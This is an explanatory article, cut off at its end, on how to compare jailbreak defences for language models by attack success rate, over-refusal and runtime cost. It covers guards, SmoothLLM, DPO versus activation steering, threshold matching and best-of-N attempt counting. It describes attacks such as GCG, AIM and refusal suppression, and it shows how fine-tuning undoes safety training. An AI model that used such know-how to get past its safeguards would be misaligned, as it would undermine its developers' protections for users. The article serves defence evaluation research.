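# Comparing jailbreak defences on robustness, accuracy and runtime cost

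## What is being compared when two jailbreak defences are compared?

Companies that release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold. Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of methods for finding jailbreaks and a smaller number of defences, which are methods for stopping them. Some defences retrain the model, some change its input, and some check its output. Papers that propose a defence usually report the percentage of attacks it stops, and this is usually higher than the percentage for earlier defences. Interpreting that percentage requires many details that the headline figure leaves out.

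The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a harmless example, such as the one in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024). Kim and colleagues defined an output as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They collected 3,552 questions that invite the word, on subjects from fairy tales to sport, and kept 285 for testing. For example, when asked what colour red and blue make, an ordinary model answers "purple", which is an unsafe output. A model they had trained to avoid the word replied that the result is a colour somewhere between the two.

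The harmful goal is what the attacker wants from the model, here an answer with "purple" in it. In a real test it is a request for something prohibited, and test sets often hold fifty or a hundred of these. The attack is the procedure that turns the goal into the prompt the attacker sends. The base model is the model without a defence. The judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. A text search can check for "purple" without error, but "harmful" has no such precise definition, and real judges make mistakes.

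In the formal definition from *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), the judge receives the response and the original goal but not the prompt the attacker sent, because the attack may have changed the wording too much for a comparison to make sense. A separate survey about guards, also titled *SoK*, by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), covers systems in which a second program, the guard, screens the traffic. It formally defines an attack on such a system as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and the response is still harmful.

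### Where a defence can act

A defence can intervene at several points between training a model and showing a user its answer, and its drawbacks depend on where it intervenes.

The earliest is training. The developer shows the model acceptable and unacceptable answers and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the acceptable ones more likely. For the purple problem, these were pairs of answers to the same question, one with the word "purple" and one without. Training requires computation, data and expertise in advance, but running the finished model takes about as much computation as before. Xu and colleagues point out, however, that each new model needs its own round of training.

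An input guard is a separate classifier that screens each request before the main model receives it. It adds one run of a model, usually a smaller one, per request, plus the memory to keep that model loaded. The added compute is partly offset because the main model doesn't run on blocked requests.

A prompt change lets the request through but alters the text. The operator might add a standing safety instruction, or have another model paraphrase what the user wrote. The instruction adds a few tokens (the word fragments that models process) to every request, while paraphrasing requires an extra model call.

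Other defences, such as *TERM* (2026), intervene inside the model while it generates. They shift its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token) or change the odds of particular tokens coming next. Xu and colleagues list four defences that work during generation and give the runtime of each as a single pass through the model. Shifting activations requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a closed model over the internet don't have.

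An output check examines what the model has written. For the purple problem, Kim and colleagues found that a crude search for the word "purple" worked where training and input defences failed. Practical output checks use a classifier, or a second model that rewrites the answer. Users have to wait if the check needs the full response before it can run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that avoids this delay by scoring the response at every token, so it can stop a reply midway.

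Repeated sampling takes the most computation at run time. The best-known example is SmoothLLM, which is described in full in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority. The reasoning is that many attack prompts stop working when a few characters change. Each prompt needs N model runs instead of one, with N typically 20 or less.

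These categories overlap. SmoothLLM changes the input, generates several responses and inspects them; Xu and colleagues class it as an output filter, which is defensible but not obvious. Deployed systems also combine kinds of defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the Anthropic system, runs a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the first check flags. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second check. The compute such a system needs depends partly on who is using it, because suspicious-looking traffic takes more compute to screen.

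### Three measures

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the judge counts a success. With n goals, and J_i equal to 1 if the attack on goal i succeeds and 0 if it fails,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i .$$

On the purple questions the undefended model Vicuna had an ASR of 89.1% before anyone attacked it at all. (Researchers disagree about how many attempts per goal should go into J_i, and the choice can move the result a long way.)

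The second measure, harm to ordinary use, needs two numbers. The over-refusal rate measures how often the system refuses harmless requests. Capability retention measures how much of the base model's performance on ordinary tasks remains, since a defence can also make the system's answers worse. SmoothLLM has this second effect. Robey found that Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with twenty copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed. The score can drop without any refusals because the model is answering slightly garbled questions.

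Runtime overhead is the computation, time or memory that a defence adds to each request. Wang and colleagues subtract the average response time without the guard from the average with it, and do the same for peak GPU memory. Xu and colleagues also count tokens.

A defence can do well on any two of robustness, usefulness and runtime while failing on the third. One that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and needs almost no compute, since the model need not run, but it is useless. Kim and colleagues give the example of a system that always answers "I don't know", and Robey gives one that never outputs anything. Having no defence keeps every capability and adds no runtime, but does nothing to stop attacks. A team of careful people who read each answer before release might do well on robustness and usefulness, but with a delay of hours.

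Xu and colleagues warn about a less obvious cheat, a trivial defence that answers every request with safe-looking but uninformative text. It could pass an over-refusal test that only searches for refusals, which is a good reason to test capability as well. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they compared, 20 evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

Real systems involve milder versions of the same trade-off. Anthropic prioritised robustness above everything else in its first prototype. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a dangerous field, but it also refused far more than later versions did. The improved version that Sharma and colleagues report refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, against 14% without the classifiers.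 It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues had a system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and used much less computation. An operator can make a decision with figures like these, but not with the 95% alone, because the prototype might have matched it.

Papers differ in which measures they report. *DoubtProbe* (2026) reports all three for its defence, including both average and slowest response times. *TERM* plots attacks stopped against over-refusal, and its defence beats seven others on both measures for three base models, but the plot does not show running cost. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) considers safety and usefulness together throughout, because a defence can lead on one at the expense of the other. Its example is Llama Guard, a widely used guard model that leads on safety but loses usefulness.

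Robey's thesis contains one of the earlier attempts to write down what a defence should achieve, in a chapter based on a 2023 preprint. There are four demands:

- **Attack mitigation.** The defence should reduce the attack's success, both in experiments and provably, and should hold against an attacker who adapts to it.
- **Non-conservatism.** The defended model should still generate realistic text.
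- **Efficiency.** The defence should avoid retraining and should use as few queries as possible.
- **Compatibility.** It should work with any model, open or closed.

The first three correspond fairly well to the three measures, while compatibility concerns where a defence can be used at all. The list also favours some defences over others. A ban on retraining rules out alignment training before the comparison starts, while SmoothLLM, a wrapper that fits around any model, meets the compatibility demand by design. Which demands seem natural depends on who has to run the defence. Sharma and colleagues, who work for a company that controls its own model, ask for robustness to universal jailbreaks, practical viability and the flexibility to cover new threats, but not for compatibility with other companies' models.

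### A score belongs to a whole set-up

A defence's ASR also depends on the base model, the settings, the attack, the judge and the test prompts. Changing any one of these can move the score more than switching to a different defence would.

How much a defence appears to help depends partly on the base model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran one attack, with fifteen attempts per goal, against several undefended models. It succeeded on all 100 goals with Vicuna and on 2 with Llama 2, so a defence tested on Llama 2 against that attack can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by at most two percentage points. Luo and Han ran their main defence tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because more attacks succeeded on those models, which left more room for defences to differ. A defence can also make a particular model more vulnerable. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking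 Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that paraphrasing the prompt raised the ASR of Mistral-7B above its undefended level, which did not happen with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt ran only once in that study, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Settings matter nearly as much. With two copies of each prompt and 10% of characters changed, SmoothLLM cut one attack's success rate on Vicuna from 98.0% to 13.9%, 19.1% or 39.8%, depending only on how it changed the characters. Guards have a similar setting, the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a guard block more attacks but also more harmless requests. The chosen setting is the defence's operating point, and each operating point has its own score.

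The choice of attack alone can decide the result. After one form of training, all three models in the purple experiment avoided the word on every plain test question. Kim and colleagues then attacked the models with full access to their weights, keeping the same judge and definition of harm, and the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

The choice of judge can also change the measured attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one attack at 96.0% with a rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and at 2.7% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing the response was. They read the final responses from one of the target models and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request. Counting these as successes inflates the ASR, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking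 Evaluators* (2026) also notes, and makes the base model look weaker than it is.

A comparison can also mislead when the defence and the judge share a definition of harm. An output filter that blocks exactly what the judge would count as harmful gets a perfect score by construction, and Kim and colleagues found that simple output filtering essentially solves some existing benchmarks this way. SmoothLLM has a version of this problem. In Robey's formal definition, the same judge function decides the vote and scores the result, so a harmful response that the judge misses is counted in neither.

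The results also depend on the test prompts, both harmful and harmless. Luo and Han mention that AdvBench, an early and popular set of harmful goals, contains duplicates, so a defence that handles one repeated goal well gets credit for it several times. Some harmless test sets resemble everyday use, while XSTest and OR-Bench consist of innocent requests close to the safety boundary. A guard that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic could easily refuse a much larger share of those, so comparing its 0.05% with another guard's score on XSTest would mostly reflect the difference between the two sets of prompts.

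## What must be held equal between defences of different kinds?

A guard has a threshold, a steering method has a strength, and a retrained model has neither, so researchers can't compare the three by giving them identical settings. They can instead give every defence the same base model and version, system prompt, decoding settings, safety data and tuning effort, and test them all on the same prompts, none of which were used for tuning. They can also adjust the defences until all of them refuse harmless requests equally often, which can reverse a ranking.

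### Conditions around the defence

Defences must be compared on the same version of the base model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe. Across 18 tests on public updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Researchers who tested one defence before such an update and another after it would mistake the effect of the update for a difference between the defences. The model's mode must also be the same. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Pangu-Embedded-7B responded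 safely to 99.8% of plain harmful requests in its ordinary mode and to 75.0% in its reasoning mode.

The system prompt is the text an operator places at the start of every conversation. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) reports that changing it altered how well both attacks and defences worked, and lists the prompts used. Vicuna's briefly describes a helpful assistant, while Llama 2's tells the model at some length to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Llama 2's prompt is therefore already a prompt defence, and a study that keeps it for one method but drops it for another gives the first method an extra defence.

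Decoding settings control how randomly the model picks each token. The main one is temperature, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that ASR for its defended models rose with temperature, steeply above 0.8 on one test set. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that raising the temperature changed ASR little for most models when each prompt had one attempt, but increased it greatly when the best of many attempts counted. A comparison therefore has to use the same temperature and number of attempts for every defence. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend matching the number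 of attempts.

Safety data can matter more than the method that uses it. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a small model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. One attack succeeded on 25.0% of goals after training on 5,000 pairs from a public safety data set, but on 0.3% after training on 5,406 pairs filtered so that each held one safe and one unsafe answer. If a new defence uses its own data set and the baselines use an older one, the improvement could come entirely from the data.

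Training methods can't always be compared on the same data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, set out to vary only the training method. Two of their methods used the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless. The third, a preference method called ORPO, needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, ORPO brought the attack success rate on one test to 0.0%, against 31.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. They credit preference training, but the data also differed. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, had a similar problem because only one of their five steering methods explicitly preserved refusals of harmful requests. They built versions of the other four that did so too.

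Tuning effort is harder for outsiders to see. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reran a published jailbreak detector, MTK, with about fifty random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The seed in the released code ranked first for three of the four base models and second for the fourth. They don't guess how the developers chose it, but a rival defence tested with one arbitrary seed would start at a disadvantage either way.

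Finally, prompts used for tuning make poor test prompts, because the settings already fit them. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-similarity guard's threshold raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On replies to new kinds of request, the same threshold flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other.

### The operating point

The usual way to set a guard's threshold starts from a target, say refusing 1% of harmless requests. The operator has the guard score a calibration set C of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. For a target rate α, with s(x) as the score of prompt x and Q as the quantile, Tehabsim and colleagues write this as

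$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big).$$

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits just below the ten highest scores.

Suppose two papers each report one guard at one threshold (the numbers here are invented). Guard A lets 5% of attacks through and refuses 8% of harmless requests, while guard B lets 12% of attacks through and refuses 1% of harmless requests. The third row shows guard A with its threshold raised until it also refuses 1% of harmless requests, so that the two guards can be compared on attacks alone.

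| Guard | Harmless requests refused | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| A, as published | 8% | 5% |
| B, as published | 1% | 12% |
| A, reset to match B | 1% | 20% |

At the same over-refusal rate, B lets through eight percentage points fewer attacks than A, which reverses the ranking. A's lead came from its stricter setting. Nobody has tested B at an 8% over-refusal rate, so the table doesn't show which guard is better there. An operator who can tolerate that rate would need B's result too.

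Defences should be matched on the false-alarm rate each one actually reaches on the same harmless test prompts, whatever rate was targeted. Guan and colleagues set several monitors to a target of 5% false alarms. One probe then caught 98.6% of harmful responses, and Qwen3Guard, a guard model, caught 96.8%. But on the test set the probe flagged 19.0% of safe responses and Qwen3Guard 5.6%. The calibration set had only 51 safe responses, too few to place a threshold precisely. A larger set doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give 5% false alarms on curated instructions, and it then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the base model.

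Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would use. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a threshold that flagged 7.6%, it caught every attack. So a two-point difference in over-refusal could determine whether the same detector appears to catch few attacks or all of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a similar drop in detection at strict thresholds for a related kind of attack.

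A matched comparison takes four steps:

1. Run each defence at a range of settings, from barely active to very strict.
2. At each setting, record the over-refusal rate on one shared set of harmless tuning prompts.
3. Choose the setting of each defence that comes closest to the agreed rate, such as 1%.
4. Measure ASR and over-refusal at those settings on fresh prompts, and report both.

Sweeping a guard's threshold takes little compute, because the researcher can save the scores from one run and try any threshold on them afterwards. Sweeping steering strength takes more, because the model has to answer every prompt again at each strength. The steering sweep also needs to cover the whole range, because more steering doesn't reliably mean more refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, Guan and colleagues found that raising the strength of one method from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered ASR from 30.6% to 26.0%, but at 1.5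 ASR rose to 47.4%, above the undefended 39.6%. With another method, applied at one particular layer, the strongest setting raised ASR from 38.8% to 61.8% and cut over-refusal from 11.5% to 2.0%, even though the vector was supposed to point towards safe answers. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also plots ASR against strength, for vectors meant to change a range of behaviours, and some of them raised ASR under attack by more than 30 points.

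The strictness of some defences is hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its detections. A safety prompt can be reworded but has no natural scale of strictness, and changing how strict a trained model is usually takes another training run. To compare such a defence with an adjustable one, the researcher can set the adjustable one to the same over-refusal rate. No matching is needed if one defence is better on both measures at the settings tested, as with the defence in *TERM*. However, the plot in *TERM* has only one point per method, so it doesn't show how the rivals would do at other settings.

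### A shift towards refusal, or better discrimination

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, looked at why some defences gain safety at the expense of helpfulness. They tested 28 defences and combinations on LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. For each request they asked the model whether it would comply or refuse, and read off the probability it gave to refusing. They then compared this with the undefended model in two ways. The mean shift is the change in average refusal probability, taken separately for harmful and harmless requests:

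$$\text{Shift}_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[p_{\text{defended}}(x) - p_{\text{base}}(x)\big].$$

The distance change measures whether the refusal probabilities for harmful and harmless requests have moved further apart.

Safety instructions in the system prompt and safety training mostly produced a "safety shift", in which the model became more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. Rewriting the query, for example by first having the model state the user's intention, mostly produced "harmfulness discrimination", which widens the gap between refusal rates for the two kinds of request. Adding random noise to the input had little of either effect. The same two patterns appeared in a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B.

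Only discrimination is a gain at a matched operating point. Suppose the model gives every request a refusal score r(x) and refuses when the score exceeds t. A pure shift adds the same amount c to every score, and

$$r(x) + c > t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(x) > t - c,$$

so the shift does just what a lower threshold would have done. Take three harmful requests with scores 9, 6 and 3, and three harmless ones with 5, 2 and 1. If the model may refuse no harmless request, the best threshold is 5, which stops two of the three harmful ones. Add 3 to every score and the best threshold becomes 8, which stops the same two. But if a defence recognises that the harmless request scored 5 is innocent and lowers it to 2, the threshold can drop to 2 and all three harmful requests are stopped.

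A defence that only makes the model refuse more readily can still be useful, because an ordinary chat model has no refusal threshold for the operator to lower. But a sentence in the system prompt may have the same effect with almost no extra computation, so a defence that needs more computation has to offer more than that.

The distinction is less clear in the model's actual responses. On MOSSBench, a test whose harmless requests look suspicious, the larger LLaVA model without a defence refused 30% of harmful requests and answered 96% of harmless ones. Safety fine-tuning changed these rates to 49% and 88%, and adding a safety instruction to the fine-tuned model changed them to 74% and 62%, which looks like a shift towards refusing both kinds of request. Stating the user's intention first raised both of the smaller model's rates, from 14% and 97% to 20% and 99%, but lowered the larger model's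 refusals of harmful requests from 30% to 26%. Long and colleagues warn that nobody has validated their probability measure as a measure of the model's real preferences. Its ranking of defences correlated only moderately with the ranking based on actual responses (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Their results also allow a matched comparison, because three defences each answered 88% of the harmless MOSSBench requests on the larger model. Fine-tuning alone refused 49% of harmful requests, fine-tuning with the intention step refused 50%, and a longer system prompt with no training refused 53%. With 196 harmful requests, these differences are small enough to be noise. At that rate of answering harmless requests, the study gives little reason to choose training over the longer prompt.

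### Preference training against activation steering

Guan and colleagues' main experiment was a matched comparison of DPO and three steering methods. They used three base models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) and gave every method the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. DPO trained the model to prefer the safe answer. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averaged the activations for safe and unsafe answers separately, then added the difference between the averages to the model's activations as it ran. Probe steering took its direction from a classifier trained to distinguish safe activations from unsafe ones. Flow steering trained a small network to move activations from the unsafe region towards the safe one.

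They tested each defence with two fixed, published attacks, AIM and refusal suppression. They measured over-refusal with the harmless prompts in XSTest, and capability with tests of knowledge (MMLU), mathematics and programming. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples, as an operator might to adapt a model to a new job, and tested again without repeating the DPO or recomputing the steering. The table gives averages over the three base models before and after fine-tuning.

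| Method | ASR, AIM | ASR, refusal suppression | Over-refusal | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% | 65.9% → 66.1% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% | 65.3% → 66.6% |
| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% | 66.3% → 65.9% |
| Probe steering | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% | 65.7% → 66.1% |
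| Flow steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% | 61.6% → 60.0% |

CAA and probe steering hardly changed anything. DPO stopped far more attacks than Flow at almost the same average over-refusal, 27.7% against 28.1%, but the rates differed more on individual models. On the small Qwen model, DPO refused 69.2% of harmless prompts and Flow 63.2%, compared with 47.6% for the undefended model, so part of DPO's lead there may come from strictness. On the other two models, DPO had both lower ASR and lower over-refusal, so its advantage is clear without matching their over-refusal rates. On Llama, it reduced the ASR of both attacks to 0% while refusing slightly fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model, which a general increase in refusals couldn't explain. Flow's loss on MMLU came from the small Qwen model, whose score fell from 57.6% to 43.2%. Its average scores in mathematics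 and programming stayed close to the undefended model's or above them.

Fine-tuning on harmless data undid much of DPO's protection. On the larger Qwen model, AIM's success rate rose from 6.7% to 86.9%. The same fine-tuning also made the undefended models easier to attack, so DPO should be compared with the fine-tuned versions of those models. After fine-tuning, DPO's over-refusal rate was within about two points of the undefended rate on every base model, so the comparison is close to a matched operating point. DPO still had the lower attack success rate in all six pairings of model and attack, and the gap under AIM ranged from 9 points on the larger Qwen to 44 on the smaller. DPO therefore kept some of its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

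The amount of data can also change which defence does better. With 200 filtered pairs and the small Qwen model, refusal suppression succeeded on 33.5% of goals against DPO and 27.4% against Flow. With all 5,406 pairs, it succeeded on 0.3% and 25.6%. Both comparisons give the two defences the same amount of data, but the results favour Flow for an operator with few examples and DPO for one with many. Neither comparison matches the defences on over-refusal.

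Guan and colleagues held the base models, training pairs, attacks, judge and later fine-tuning equal, but tuning effort differed. DPO used one fixed recipe, while each steering method got a search over four layers, with its strength fixed in advance. That search used 64 StrongREJECT prompts under refusal suppression, and the final test appears to include them, since it covers essentially all of StrongREJECT under the same attack. The overlap should favour steering, but steering still did worse than DPO. Choosing layers by initial attack success rate can also favour a layer that holds up poorly after fine-tuning. For Flow on Llama, AIM initially succeeded on 7.7% of goals with a different layer and 15.3% with the layer in the main test, but after fine-tuning the rates were 71.2% and 9.9%. Most of these results come from a single training run, and none of the attacks adapted to the defence.

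### Control conditions

The comparison above includes an undefended model but not one given a plain safety prompt, so it can't show whether a one-sentence instruction would have matched Flow. A study needs at least three kinds of control.

The undefended model shows how many attacks would have failed anyway and how many harmless requests the model already refused. It should run with the same system prompt and decoding settings as the defended versions. For a defence that retrains the model, it is also worth training a second version on ordinary data, because Guan and colleagues' results show that harmless training alone can change ASR by tens of points. For steering, the equivalent control is a simpler vector. *NeuroArmor* (2026), which steers each prompt using safe variants of it, includes a plain safety vector to test whether any push towards safety would be enough. The plain vector helped,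 though much less than the full method.

A safety prompt takes few resources and sometimes works better than safety fine-tuning. On the larger LLaVA model, a system prompt with six worked examples refused 52% of harmful MOSSBench requests and answered 92% of harmless ones, compared with 49% and 88% for fine-tuning. On the smaller model, fine-tuning refused 50% of harmful requests, compared with 37% for the prompt, but answered fewer harmless ones.

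When a defence combines several parts, each part should also be tested alone. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) does this for training that teaches a model to reason about why a request is harmful. Llama-2-7B had an average ASR of 39.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 26.0% with safety examples but no reasoning, and 28.5% with reasoning but no safety examples. If the two effects added up, the combination would reach about 15%. It reached 7.6%, so the parts seem to reinforce each other. Average scores on ordinary tasks stayed between 43.8% and 45.3% in all four versions, but those scores don't measure over-refusal. Long and colleagues found an even larger gain from combining parts on MM-SafetyBench, another image-and-text test. The smaller LLaVA model refused 15% of harmful requests with worked examples alone, 20% with fine-tuning alone, and 60% with both. With both, it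 also answered fewer harmless requests, 90% compared with 97% for the examples alone and 95% for fine-tuning alone. To show how much of the gain comes from better telling harmful requests from harmless ones, each part would have to be tested alone at stricter settings, until it also answered only 90% of harmless requests.

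## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Two defences can have the same base model and over-refusal rate but attack success rates (ASRs) that aren't comparable, because the researchers who tested them defined success differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, sets out when it makes sense to compare two ASRs. Its examples compare attacks and models, but the reasoning also applies to defences, since a defended model is itself a model that can be attacked.

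The paper starts with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. The researchers use these percentages to estimate survival among future patients. Statisticians call the quantity that a study tries to estimate its estimand. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one would be invalid, however many patients took part.

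Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands must be worth comparing. They also require each number to accurately measure its own estimand, which they call measurement validity. A trial that used three-year survival for both groups would lack validity if the hospital had recorded some dead patients as alive.

The quantity an ASR estimates depends on which harmful goals the test is meant to represent, what counts as success, what the attacker may do, and how the results of several attempts combine into one result per goal. Papers often leave out some of these details. Chouldechova and colleagues found many ambiguous definitions of ASR in the literature, and the code released with papers often omits the calculation.

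### Several success rates from the same results

Suppose a researcher tries three variants of an attack on four harmful goals, with these invented results:

| Goal | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | failure | failure |
| 2 | success | failure | success |
| 3 | failure | success | failure |
| 4 | failure | failure | failure |

Let J_iv be 1 if variant v succeeds on goal i and 0 otherwise, with n goals and V variants. The average ASR treats every attempt equally:

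$$\text{ASR}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V} J_{iv} = \frac{4}{12} \approx 33\%.$$

An attacker who has to use one variant for every goal would choose A, the best of the three:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best variant}} = \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{iv} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%.$$

An attacker who can try all three variants on each goal needs only one of them to work:

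$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any variant}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v} J_{iv} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%.$$

All three figures are correct, and researchers have published each kind as "the" attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even the more specific label "Top-1" refers to the success rate of the best single variant in one well-known paper and to success with any variant in another.

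The any-variant formula also works for repeated attempts with one prompt. If J_ik records the result of attempt k on goal i, the ASR within K attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\le K} J_{ik}.$$

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful on a goal only if all K attempts succeed. That rate falls as K grows, while the ASR within K attempts rises. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but the ASR within K attempts is more relevant to an operator who wants to prevent every harmful answer.

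Attack success rates also depend on the goals tested. Papers sometimes report that a model is more vulnerable in one area, such as adult content, than in another, such as crime, without matching the difficulty of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. A claim that a defence works better against one kind of harm than another has the same weakness.

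### How small chances add up

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39% over 50 attempts and 98% over 392. A defence that cut the chance per attempt to 0.1% would lower the 392-attempt figure to 32%, but an attacker who made ten times as many attempts would again have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

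In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their attack on a Llama 2 chat model, against 0.31 for an established attack, GCG. For their own attack, they collected 392 responses per goal, eight at each of 49 settings of the model, and picked the most promising one to judge. For GCG, the prompt for each goal was refined over 500 steps, but they collected only one response from the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. They suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful on a goal if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps had worked. Nobody has published that figure, so it remains unclear which attack is stronger.

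Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which tested 17 attacks on eight models. Each attack had about 50 attempts per goal, but the baseline, which sent each request as written, had only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline on Llama 2 with 50 responses per request at a high temperature, its attack success rate reached 0.83. In the original evaluation, the best attack scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two evaluations used different judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but simple repetition may account for much of the sophisticated attacks' apparent success.

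A defence study can make the same mistake in the other direction. If it allows one attempt per goal and an earlier study allowed fifteen, the new defence will look stronger than it is. (The extra copies of a prompt that SmoothLLM runs internally are not attempts in this sense, because the attacker gets one response. They count towards runtime.)

The formula above uses one p for every goal, but some goals are much easier for an attacker than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each goal its own probability, p_i, and averages over goals:

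$$E[\text{ASR}_K] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

Allowing more attempts per goal can separate two defences that look identical on a single attempt. Suppose one defence always stops the attack on 80 of 100 goals and never stops it on the other 20. Another stops each attempt on any goal independently with 80% probability. Both have an expected attack success rate of 20% with one attempt. With 49 attempts, the first defence's rate is still 20%, while the second's is almost 100%.

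Differences between goals also explain why Chouldechova and colleagues found that a higher temperature mattered mainly when the attacker had many attempts. On Llama 2, the higher temperature made some goals harder to reach but raised the chance of success on many others from almost zero to a small one.

The number of responses allowed per goal can also change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna. One succeeded on 32% of goals with a single response per goal, and the other on 64% with up to 25. When they allowed both at most five responses, the first rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. The change also left the second attack with one line of search instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show whether a defence blocks a goal or only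 delays the attacker. This curve describes only attackers who keep to a fixed method, and one who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts.

### Test prompts that break no rule

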